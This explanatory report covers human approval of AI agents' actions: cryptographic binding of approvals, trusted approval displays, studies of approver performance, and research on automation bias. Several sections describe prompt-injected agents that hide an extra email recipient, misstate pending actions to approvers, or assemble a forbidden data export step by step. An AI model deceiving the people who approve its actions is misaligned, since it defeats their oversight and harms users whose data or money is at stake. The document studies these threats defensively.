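- Only the owner of a device can register a user's first passkey.
- The approval page shows the same action that it asks the phone to sign. Maya has to rely on the page for this, because a passkey device doesn't display what it signs.

| Guarantee | Assumptions it needs |
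|---|---|
| The person approved the exact action that ran | All three |
| The person's device signed the digest of the action that ran | Secure registration of the first passkey |
| An outsider can verify which device signed which digest | Secure registration of the first passkey |
| Each approval allowed at most one execution | None of the three |

When the researchers removed any one assumption, Tamarin found an attack on the guarantees that depended on it. The guarantee that matters most to Maya therefore depends partly on her attention, which a proof about the protocol cannot ensure. The other guarantees are more dependable because engineers can secure passkey registration. ASU, for example, requires a one-time token sent to the user through a separate channel.

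The proof also assumes that nobody can find two actions with the same SHA-256 digest. It doesn't model expiry times or the free text that a standing permission leaves open. It applies to the model, not to the gateway's roughly 5,600 lines of Python. The researchers tested that code separately, but a bug could still break a guarantee that holds for the model.

### Whether a second device helps

Kodathala and colleagues tested what the phone contributes by comparing ASU with a version that showed the same trusted prompt on the agent's own computer and required no signature. The two gave equal results in 137 of 140 comparisons in the researchers' own scenarios and in every comparison based on AgentDojo, a public set of prompt injection attacks.

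The three exceptions arose because only ASU offered the "allow similar" option, not because of the phone. For a simulated approver who sometimes overlooked a changed recipient, this option reduced one attack's success rate from 20% to 0%. For another who approved 30% of requests without reading them, it raised the rate from 30% to 70%, because a single careless approval also covered later actions.

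The researchers report that adding a phone as a second device made no measurable difference. In their set-up, the local prompt was bound to be as trustworthy as the phone, because the attacker controlled the agent but never the computer's display. A phone helps when malicious code on the computer alters the prompt or presses the button itself, which they did not test. It also keeps the passkey out of the agent's reach, which matters if a company later has to prove to an auditor or a bank that someone approved the action. A team that needs neither protection can start with a trusted prompt on the same computer and focus on binding.

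## What the person should see before approving

Binding ensures that the payment that runs is the one Maya approved. It doesn't help if she misunderstood what she was approving, and she usually has only the approval prompt to judge by.

Kodathala and colleagues illustrate the problem with an email. A user asks an agent to send a report to their boss. An attacker has taken over the agent, which prepares the email but blind-copies a second address. If the agent writes the approval prompt, the prompt correctly lists the report, the boss's address and the subject line but omits the second recipient. If software outside the agent builds the prompt from the email itself, both addresses appear at the top.

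### Prompts written by the agent

When an agent writes the approval prompt, the approver judges the action by a description from the party under review. That description is usually accurate when the agent is working properly, but it is least reliable in the cases the approval step exists to stop. An agent that has been diverted still writes the description, and a mistaken agent repeats its mistake in it.

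Reading the description of the email carefully does not protect the approver, because the description matches the task perfectly. Practitioners have already reported that agents in deployed products misstated pending actions to the people approving them.

People are also poor at noticing when something is wrong with an agent. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, had 303 participants do realistic tasks, such as choosing a candidate to hire, with help from a compromised agent. Only 8.6% noticed the deception. The participants were not answering approval prompts, so this figure doesn't measure how often approvers would catch a deception. But it suggests that a person's suspicion won't make up for a false description.

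Products vary widely in what they display when they ask for approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 production systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent works. By default, ChatGPT's actions and the agent Manus ask whether to allow the action and give no context. Claude Code displays the raw command, which a programmer can often judge but most other people can't. For file edits, it displays the lines that will change. GitHub Copilot's agent mode starts with a summary that the user can expand. The most detailed displays tend to accompany file edits and whole plans. Prompts for single commands, which people see most often, usually contain one line.

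### From signed documents to agent actions

Engineers met the same problem with digital signatures. A person signing a contract on a computer relies on the screen to show the contract the signature will cover, a requirement known as "what you see is what you sign". Josang and Alfayyadh point out in *Robust WYSIWYS* that the security of a signature therefore depends on the integrity of the computer as well as the strength of the cryptography.

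Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues object in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS* that the phrase is literally false, because a signer never sees a document's bits, only one possible representation of them. The same is true of an agent's action. Maya can't see a deletion directly, so it matters which software produced the representation she sees, and from what data.

Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, carries the requirement over to AI agents under the name Consent Integrity. It has four conditions:

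1. **Truthful rendering.** A trusted program works out what to display from the action itself, never from the agent's description.
2. **Faithfulness.** The display includes every fact that matters for security, such as where data will go, whether downloaded code will run, whether the action reads passwords or keys, and whether it destroys anything irreversibly.
3. **Trusted path.** The agent can't draw over the prompt or answer it.
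4. **Binding to execution.** The consent covers only the action on display.

The second condition is the hardest to meet. A bank customer can understand a transfer from its amount and payee, but a command such as `python3 deploy.py` doesn't show what the script will do, so Weng's program also reads the script. Because no program can work out the effect of every command, Weng settles for a weaker rule. If the program can't classify an action, the prompt must mark it as uninspectable, and the program must never let it through as safe.

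### The cost of admitting ignorance

Weng tested a prototype on two public collections that other people had compiled. One lists ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs and yielded 1,330 abusive commands. The other contains 28,798 examples of normal use.

| Result | Abusive commands | Ordinary commands |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that identifies a specific danger | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| Prompt that marks the action uninspectable | 59.5% | 87.0% |
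| No prompt | 10.0% | 4.1% |

Every abusive command that passed silently used a program on the prototype's trust list, the list of programs it may clear without asking the user. A shorter list would let fewer abuses through but interrupt the user more often. Weng reduced the silent passes from 15.0% to 10.0% by teaching the prototype to recognise more kinds of dangerous access, but argues that a program which only analyses commands before they run can't avoid this trade-off.

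The "uninspectable" mark is also a poor warning, since it appeared more often on ordinary commands than on abusive ones. Most of the ordinary commands that received it were marked only because the program wasn't on the trust list. An approver who saw the mark would know the display was incomplete, but would still have to work out the command alone.

The 87.0% probably overstates the burden in daily work. The collection covers 6,503 programs, including many obscure ones. Most developers use a small set repeatedly and could add those to the list. On the other hand, the prototype has never supervised a real agent. Weng assumes that there is a trusted path and that every action passes through the program, and does not settle whether people understand a truthful display.

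A web form is easier to explain than a shell command because it has separate fields for the recipient and the amount. Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, built a prompt for browser agents that takes these values from the form about to be submitted, not from the label on its button. The prompt appears in the browser's own frame, which a web page can't alter. It also shows whether the user's instruction mentioned the recipient and amount, and makes refusal the default.

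No attack in the 24-scenario test succeeded with this prompt, and agents completed 78% of the legitimate tasks. But the approvers were simulated, and the paper gives inconsistent ranges for the rate of successful attacks without the prompt (68% to 100% and 80% to 100%). The note about who supplied a value is still useful. If Maya told the agent to pay her landlord but the account number came from an invoice, she most needs to check that number.

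### Fifteen models as stand-in approvers

Kodathala and colleagues compared agent-written prompts with displays that trusted software had built from the actual request. They used 15 language models from nine vendors as the approvers and did not test any people. The models judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that resembled attacks. Each model saw the user's task with either the agent's description or the trusted display.

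In the email example, all 15 models approved the action when shown the agent's description and refused it when shown the trusted display, taking each model's most likely answer. The table gives the results for the whole set.

| Measure | Agent's description | Trusted display |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks refused (catch rate) | 30% | 98% |
| Lowest and highest catch rate of any model | 13% and 52% | 90% and 100% |
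| Harmless requests refused | 0% | 16% |

The 30% mostly reflects how the researchers wrote the descriptions. Some false descriptions contained no trace of the attack, and one was identical to the description of a harmless request, so no approver could have told the two apart. Other descriptions repeated a suspicious web address, and the models usually detected it. The 98% is more informative because it shows that current models use the relevant facts when a display contains them.

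Most of the refusals of harmless requests came from a flaw in the test. To avoid using real content, the researchers had put placeholder text where the body of a message or report should have been. The trusted display showed the placeholder, and models refused to send it. Models gave this reason for 88 of the 103 refusals, and without those 88 the refusal rate for harmless requests would have been 2%. The catch rate for attacks would still be 92% if every attack refusal that mentioned a placeholder counted as a miss, so the flaw doesn't explain why the catch rate was high. The flaw shows that a fuller display gives an approver more to object to, including things that don't matter.

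The trusted display also included the agent's explanation in a box labelled as unverified. Removing the box changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model. Removing it had a much larger effect in a separate simulation, where the researchers programmed an approver to believe the agent's text whenever it was on screen. Attacks on this approver succeeded 54% of the time with either an agent-written prompt or the trusted display, but only 5% of the time when the trusted display left out the explanation.

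A person could behave like either of these approvers. A model processes the whole display every time, while a person in a hurry may read one friendly sentence and approve. The 98% is therefore not an estimate of how often people would spot the second recipient.

### When the next action looks harmless

A truthful display of one action can still leave out the reason to refuse it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". Partway through, an injected instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are acceptable. Only someone who knows how the agent made the file and remembers the user's restriction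 can see the violation.

The proposed remedy is a prompt called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It quotes the user's restriction word for word, lists the exact file and recipient, and states the combined effect in two sentences. In the example, those sentences state that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that the action would send it to the auditor. The approver can open the recorded events behind the statement. The prompt doesn't label the action a violation, so the approver still has to compare the effect with the restriction.

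Unlike the tests with models and simulations, this study had human approvers. Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four prompts:

- **Conventional:** a short description of the action.
- **Exact action:** the description with the actual tool, file and recipient.
- **Full log:** all of this, with the user's restriction and every earlier step in order of time.
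- **Ledger:** the same facts as the full log, organised around the consequence.

After two practice rounds, each volunteer decided on twelve requests from email, document and purchasing tasks, half of them unsafe. This made 960 decisions.

| Measure | Conventional | Exact action | Full log | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Harmless requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
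| Comprehension | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Reported workload (higher is harder) | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

Volunteers with the conventional prompt approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Showing the full log alone lowered that rate to 32.5%, so added information accounted for about three quarters of the ledger's improvement over the conventional prompt.

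The benefit of organising that information is much less certain. Volunteers approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests with the ledger and 39 of 120 with the log. Adjusted for the task, its length, the order of the requests and differences between people, the ledger's rate was 7.9 points lower, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The ledger may have made no difference, or even done slight harm. Its effect on comprehension is also uncertain (an adjusted gain of 5.1 points, with an interval from −4.1 to 14.8). The evidence that it sped up decisions is a little better. It saved about five seconds, with an interval that only just excludes zero.

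The ledger did not help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. In those cases, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either prompt. Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single statement compresses such a chain too much. They suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation, but haven't tested either.

The study was exploratory and not preregistered, and volunteers who expect half the requests to be unsafe may read more closely than employees who almost never see an unsafe one. The volunteers also read statements that the researchers had written to be correct. In practice, software has to find the consequence, and the monitoring program built for the ledger detected 107 of 120 violations in a separate test. It missed seven and reported that evidence was missing for the other six. Nobody has yet tested whether approvers would catch a ledger that presented false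 information as certain, which is where automation bias would do the most damage.

When the same program blocked every action that it classified as a violation or couldn't assess, unauthorised effects fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks on one agent, and from 58 to 7 on another. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. So when software can reliably check a restriction, blocking the action protects better than showing it to a person, even with an excellent prompt.

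### The contents of a good prompt

None of these studies tested the parts of a prompt separately, so the following design rests partly on judgement. Suppose Maya asks her agent to free some disk space, and it proposes to delete `old-exports`.

| Part of the prompt | What Maya sees | Where the software gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action | "Delete the folder /work/old-exports" | The command that will run |
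| Her own words | "Ask me before you delete any folder" | Her stored message |
| Consequence | "Removes 312 files (40 GB). 9 changed this week. Cannot be undone." | The file system |
| Origin of the target | "You did not mention this folder. The agent chose it." | A comparison with her messages |
| Gaps | "Not checked: whether other programs use these files" | The limits of the checking software |
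| Agent's reason, closed until she opens it | "Looks unused (written by the agent, not verified)" | The agent |

The first row of the approval display should contain every target. Kodathala and colleagues' display puts all recipients, accounts and file paths in its title. It separates names the agent chose from the display's own labels so that one can't be mistaken for the other. It also makes invisible characters visible, and when it shortens a long value, it clearly marks that it has done so and lets the person expand it.

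Quoting Maya's rule means she doesn't have to remember it, which matters most when an approver answers hours later or didn't start the task. A generic warning is a weak substitute. When Hossain and colleagues stopped their monitoring program from comparing actions with the user's restriction, its detection rate for violations spread over several steps fell from 86.2% to 37.5%, and its false alerts tripled. They tested software, but a person who doesn't know the restriction can't check actions against it either.

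Maya can contribute knowledge the agent lacks about the consequence and the origin of the target. For example, she may know that a colleague is still adding files to the folder, and seeing "9 changed this week" would remind her. Ordinary code can count the files and check their dates, so a language model that has read the agent's notes doesn't have to write this line.

The approval request should state specifically what hasn't been checked. Maya can tell what she still needs to find out from "Not checked: whether other programs use these files", but not from "uninspectable" alone. Li and colleagues found that security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent, and that effective warnings interrupted the task and made checking easy. A link that opens the folder would help Maya more than a red banner.

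### How much to show

More detail takes longer to read, and the volunteers' results give a rough idea of the tradeoff. Adding the exact action lengthened each decision by about 7 seconds and came with a 12-point drop in unsafe approvals. Adding the restriction and the full history took another 15 seconds and came with a further 11-point drop. The exact action therefore gives the most improvement for the time it takes and belongs in every prompt. The history is worth the extra time mainly when an action sends something out or can't be undone, because a harmless-looking file may have a history that matters.

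The ledger took about 17 seconds longer than the conventional prompt. For someone who answers 50 prompts a day, that adds about 14 minutes if they keep reading at the same pace. They may well stop reading, as people tend to do with prompts they see constantly.

Fuller prompts also lead people to refuse more legitimate work. If 10 of every 1,000 requests were unsafe and the volunteers' rates still applied, the ledger would stop about 3 more unsafe requests than the conventional prompt, but it would also block about 58 more harmless ones. That trade-off makes sense for payments and deletions but not for routine file edits. The real rates would probably differ where unsafe requests are rare, but designers should still expect some extra refusals of harmless requests and give approvers an easy way to ask a question instead of refusing.

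Shortening the display can also let attacks through. In Kodathala and colleagues' simulations, a display limited to payee and amount let 20% of attacks through, compared with 6% for the full display, because it hid changes to an email's subject, body or additional recipients. A short prompt that expands on request is a reasonable compromise, as long as the part that is always visible contains every target, the consequence and any conflict with the user's own words. Trusted software should choose what goes in that part, because an agent that controlled it could hide an additional recipient without stating anything false.

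## What experiments show about automation bias

A good approval prompt can put an email's hidden recipient at the top of the screen, but the approver still has to notice the address and doubt the agent. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how people behave when a machine suggests the answer. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without checking it, or to miss a problem because the system didn't flag it.

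Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for example by approving a deletion because the agent described the folder as unused. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system gave no warning. An engineer might skim a list of commands and miss a dangerous one because a scanner flagged nothing.

### Why agreement is not evidence of bias

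Following a reliable machine is often sensible. If Maya is right 85% of the time and a tool is right 95% of the time, she makes fewer mistakes by always following the tool than by always ignoring it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which reviews research on human factors, contrasts over-reliance with disuse, in which people ignore a useful aid, often because it has raised too many false alarms. Trust is appropriate when it matches the aid's reliability.

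You can't tell from a high approval rate whether an approver is biased. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 100 of them harmful. An approver who reads each request and refuses only the harmful ones approves 900. An approver who refuses one in ten at random also approves about 900, but about 90 of those are harmful.

| Approver | Harmful actions refused | Harmless actions refused | Approval rate | Catch rate |
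|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads each request | 80 of 100 | 20 of 900 | 90% | 80% |
| Refuses at random | 10 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 90% | 10% |

Both agree with the agent 90% of the time, but only the first provides much protection.

A low catch rate doesn't prove automation bias, because people might have made the same mistakes without the advice. If 30% of doctors misdiagnose a case without help and 50% do so after wrong advice, the advice accounts for 20 of those 50 percentage points. Researchers therefore need either a group that gets no advice or a record of what each person thought before seeing the advice.

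Experiments on automation bias also need to count how often people reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the United States Military Academy with the general public, and coded both the wrong advice people followed and the correct advice they rejected. The public followed wrong advice at a rate of 9.0%, and the cadets at 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed wrong advice. A remedy that only makes people distrust a machine could lead them to follow less wrong advice but reject more correct advice.

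### Flight tasks with an imperfect aid

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published one of the founding experiments on automation bias in 1999. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, a report to NASA.

The students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. They had to press the correct button when a gauge entered a red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. The aid announced these events and recommended a response. Of 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could fail but that the other instruments were always right.

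| Average result | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, of the 6 the aid didn't announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students without the aid almost never missed the six unannounced events, so the events weren't hard to see. However, the aided students did better overall. Whether such an aid is worth using depends on how much harm each error does. For an agent that handles payments, one wrong transfer could outweigh the benefit of many correct ones.

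The students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions, even though they knew it was fallible and had accurate instruments in front of them. Overconfidence in the aid doesn't explain the errors, because the students underestimated its reliability. They estimated that it was about 81% reliable in announcing events and 82% in giving instructions, when it was 94% reliable in both.

In a further study, Skitka tested whether people make errors of commission because they don't check the other instruments or because they check and trust the computer anyway. Seventy students imagined flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges indicated a fault in the other. For each of 18 choices, they learned how reliable both sources were. They mostly followed the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that the errors happen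 mainly because people fail to check.

This supports putting the conflicting evidence in an approval prompt, but displaying it isn't always enough. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, in which people open information that contradicts the advice and follow the advice anyway. The students in the engine study had the conflict spelled out and had no other task.

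### Attention, workload and experience

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that people monitor automation less carefully when manual work competes for their attention. The review found this complacency in both beginners and experts, and concluded that simple practice doesn't remove it. An engineer who answers an agent's prompts while writing code is in a similar position.

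Much of the later evidence comes from medicine. Goddard and colleagues (2012) systematically reviewed studies of automated support, mainly in clinical decisions. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they documented how often the bias occurs and what affects it, and found that excessive reliance can lead people to adopt wrong judgements. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study in which clinicians using a diagnostic system abandoned their own correct decisions for its wrong advice in 6% of cases.

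Dratsch, Chen and colleagues found a much larger effect in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the percentage of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

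| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. These differences overstate the harm from wrong advice, because correct suggestions probably raised the figures in the first column. *Augmentation or erosion?* also cautions that the system was simulated and that the results can't be applied directly to practice.

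The type of participant and task may matter too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four studies without it used specialists doing tasks that fitted their work, while several of the other nine used paid online workers with no stake in the result. But the mammography experiment found a large effect in specialists doing a familiar kind of task.

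### Clinicians given wrong advice

Doctors with training in AI can still be vulnerable to wrong advice from a language model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the original recommendations, and the other received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

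Independent reviewers scored each physician's diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group the physician was in. The average score was 84.9% with the original recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors had no effect on the three unaltered cases, the difference on the altered cases would be about twice as large.

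But the comparison group received good advice, so the trial can't separate the harm of wrong advice from the loss of useful help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals that included a baseline. Incorrect AI recommendations reduced diagnostic accuracy significantly below that baseline, while correct ones improved it greatly.

Researchers can also measure automation bias by recording people's judgements before they see the advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI system's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. This corrected 29 wrong judgements and overturned 38 correct ones. Those 38 give a bias rate of about 7% of all assessments. The rate would be higher if it counted only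 cases where the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong. Time pressure didn't make experts overturn correct judgements more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

Scepticism about AI may offer little protection against automation bias. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians used a system that incorrectly classified some simulated patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most physicians gave those patients more doses and judged the drug more effective for them, regardless of their views on AI in general or on the system's reliability.

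People can also underuse good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed cases with or without access to a language model. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points above the physicians without access. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports that in 106 experiments reviewed by Vaccaro and colleagues, people with AI usually outperformed people alone but did slightly worse on average than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

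Evidence from everyday practice is thinner. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. The researchers interpret this as evidence against direct copying of the model's assessments. We learn less from it about whether doctors would catch a wrong assessment because, unlike the laboratory trials, this one had no planted errors.

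### Training and accountability

In the most direct test of training, it reduced one kind of automation error but not the other. Skitka assigned 144 students to work on the flight tasks alone or in pairs. One group learned that they could check the aid's instructions, a second that they must, and a third learned about both kinds of error and how to prevent them. The third group followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for the first group and 3.31 for the second, but it missed just as many events that the aid didn't announce as the other groups did.

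Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference, and neither did adding a second crew member. The second person also had arithmetic problems to solve, so the experiment didn't test an undistracted reviewer. Still, a company shouldn't assume that two busy approvers will catch what one would miss.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's result is compatible with that, since the trained students still followed more than two wrong instructions in six. The physicians' 20-hour course didn't prevent errors either, but that trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

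The evidence on accountability is similarly mixed. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated routes. Making some of them accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots in any group who reported feeling accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so the result doesn't show that logging an approver's name would have the same effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* nevertheless lists accountability among the factors that automation bias appears to vary with.

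### Explanations

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) found a benefit from one type of explanation. In the study, 101 radiologists diagnosed 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. A control group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

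Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than the control group (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2). They followed a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time when it came with reasoning, compared with 25.0% or 30.6% for a single diagnosis, depending on whether the brief accompanying text was correct. These figures on wrong diagnoses give little support to Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning helps physicians identify the model's errors.

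Some of the benefit may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it gave its reasoning and 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. The reasoning format still had an advantage after adjusting for this difference, but the advantage wasn't significant among cases where the model's correctness was the same in every format. The ranked list was clearly a poor safeguard. When its first suggestion was wrong, radiologists followed it 63.3% or 80.0% of the time, again depending on whether the explanation was correct.

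*From model failure to system harm* summarises a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points. Image-based explanations didn't make the clinicians significantly less likely to follow the AI's wrong advice.

Results may differ partly because some outputs are harder to check than others. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the output is easier than solving the problem alone. By that reasoning, a link to a recently changed file would help Maya more than a fluent paragraph about why the folder looks unused.

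### Confidence displays

A display that indicates which answers need scrutiny can help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one with 72 physicians trained in AI use in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. All evaluated six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

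The rating and the light came from averaging the assessments of three other language models, so they gave physicians new evidence about each answer. A model's statement of its own confidence might not work as well. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the case ratings together, so it can't show which one helped. A wrongly green light could itself cause automation bias.

General warnings about reliability have been less effective. Skitka's students knew that the aid could fail but still followed most of its wrong instructions. Participants in the engine study, who saw figures for both sources with each decision, chose sensibly. An agent that labels every request "AI can make mistakes" gives the approver no reason to examine one request more closely than another.

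### Deciding before seeing the advice

Asking people to decide before they see a recommendation is a cognitive forcing function, a design that interrupts quick acceptance. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. It didn't eliminate over-reliance in the pathology experiment, where experts recorded a correct judgement and then abandoned it for wrong advice in 38 assessments. No group saw the advice first, so the experiment can't show whether recording a judgement reduced that number.

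Whether doctors see the AI's opinion before or after forming their own may affect over-reliance more than overall accuracy. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI gave either the first opinion or the second. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources. A doctor who sees good advice first can benefit from relying on it, even if the same reliance would make wrong advice more harmful.

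An approval step could use this remedy by asking Maya which folders she expects to lose before showing her the agent's list. The software could then compare her answer with the proposed deletion. Nobody seems to have tested this with agents, and it would be too slow for routine actions.

### From taking advice to approving actions

Approving an agent's action resembles these tasks because a person has to accept or reject a proposal from a machine that is usually right. But several differences affect how well the numbers apply to agent approvals.

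- **Time.** The physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case. The volunteers who answered Hossain and colleagues' approval prompts typically took well under a minute.
- **Effort.** A physician has to write a diagnosis even if the advice is poor. An approver can finish with one click, and many will have their own work waiting.
- **Evidence.** The physicians had a description of the case, and the students had accurate instruments. An approver may have only a sentence written by the agent.
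- **Frequency of errors.** The advice was wrong in half the cases in the 2025 trial and in 12 of 40 mammograms in the main set. Harmful requests are probably much rarer in everyday use of agents. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* warns that more accurate automation increases the bias, so a better agent could cause fewer errors overall while its approver catches a smaller share of them.
- **Knowledge.** A doctor can't look up the correct diagnosis, but Maya knows what she asked for. She has an advantage when the question is whether she wanted a folder deleted, and much less of one when it is whether a script is safe.

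The first four differences suggest that approvers could do worse than the physicians, and the last that they could sometimes do better. The flight tasks are closest to approval work in their pace and divided attention, but they used students and a simple aid. The physician trials used language models and trained professionals, but allowed far more time. Tests with real approval prompts are better evidence of catch rates in approval work than either group of studies.

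## Human review of automated decisions in public services and law

Governments relied on people to check automated decisions long before AI agents began asking for approval. In many American courts, judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial see a score that estimates the risk of release. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible child neglect see a score for the child's chance of being removed from home within two years. In both cases, the official can disagree with the software. Because officials do this work for years on real cases, their record can show things that a short experiment with volunteers can't.

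### Green's argument against human oversight

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. He found three approaches and objected to each.

| What the policies emphasise | Policies | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on decisions made "solely" by automated means | 20 | An agency can escape the limits by adding a person who signs everything |
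| Human discretion over the final decision | 14 | People usually override algorithms in ways that make decisions worse |
| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | No policy defines it, and its usual ingredients are hard to achieve or don't help |

All three approaches assume that a person can tell when an algorithm is wrong. Green argues that most research contradicts this assumption. People reject accurate recommendations and accept inaccurate ones, and neither explanations nor training reliably corrects this. He also gives a reason to expect failure. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making their own.

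If reviewers can't catch the errors, requiring a reviewer doesn't protect anyone. Green goes further and argues that the requirement does harm, because it makes a flawed system look safe. His main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court worried about the tool's errors but accepted its use as long as judges used their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that if it is allowed to, the court's worries about errors still apply.

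Requiring human review can also shift blame onto junior staff. Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief and the companies behind the system had chosen to give it to investigators, but they blamed the investigators for the arrest. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, so investigators would have to reject 24 of every 25 matches.

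Green therefore wants to replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would have to publish a case that the algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the proposed human checks work. It could start using the algorithm only after public review and approval.

### How officials treat automated advice

According to Green, studies in several American jurisdictions found that judges often detain defendants whom the tool recommended releasing. Judges also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score, so using the tools has widened racial gaps in pretrial detention. Green reports the direction of these effects but not their size. An extra detention isn't always a mistake, since a judge may know something the score leaves out, but that doesn't easily explain a racial gap.

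Police officers in London made the opposite mistake, judging matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

People may be less inclined to defer to machines in particular than these officers suggest. In two experiments, participants assessed teachers using a prediction that contradicted other evidence. They followed an algorithm's prediction no more readily than a human expert's. But they were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, and the source of the prediction made no significant difference. Researchers call this selective adherence. Because the experiments compared the algorithm with a human expert, they can't rule out that participants relied too much on both.

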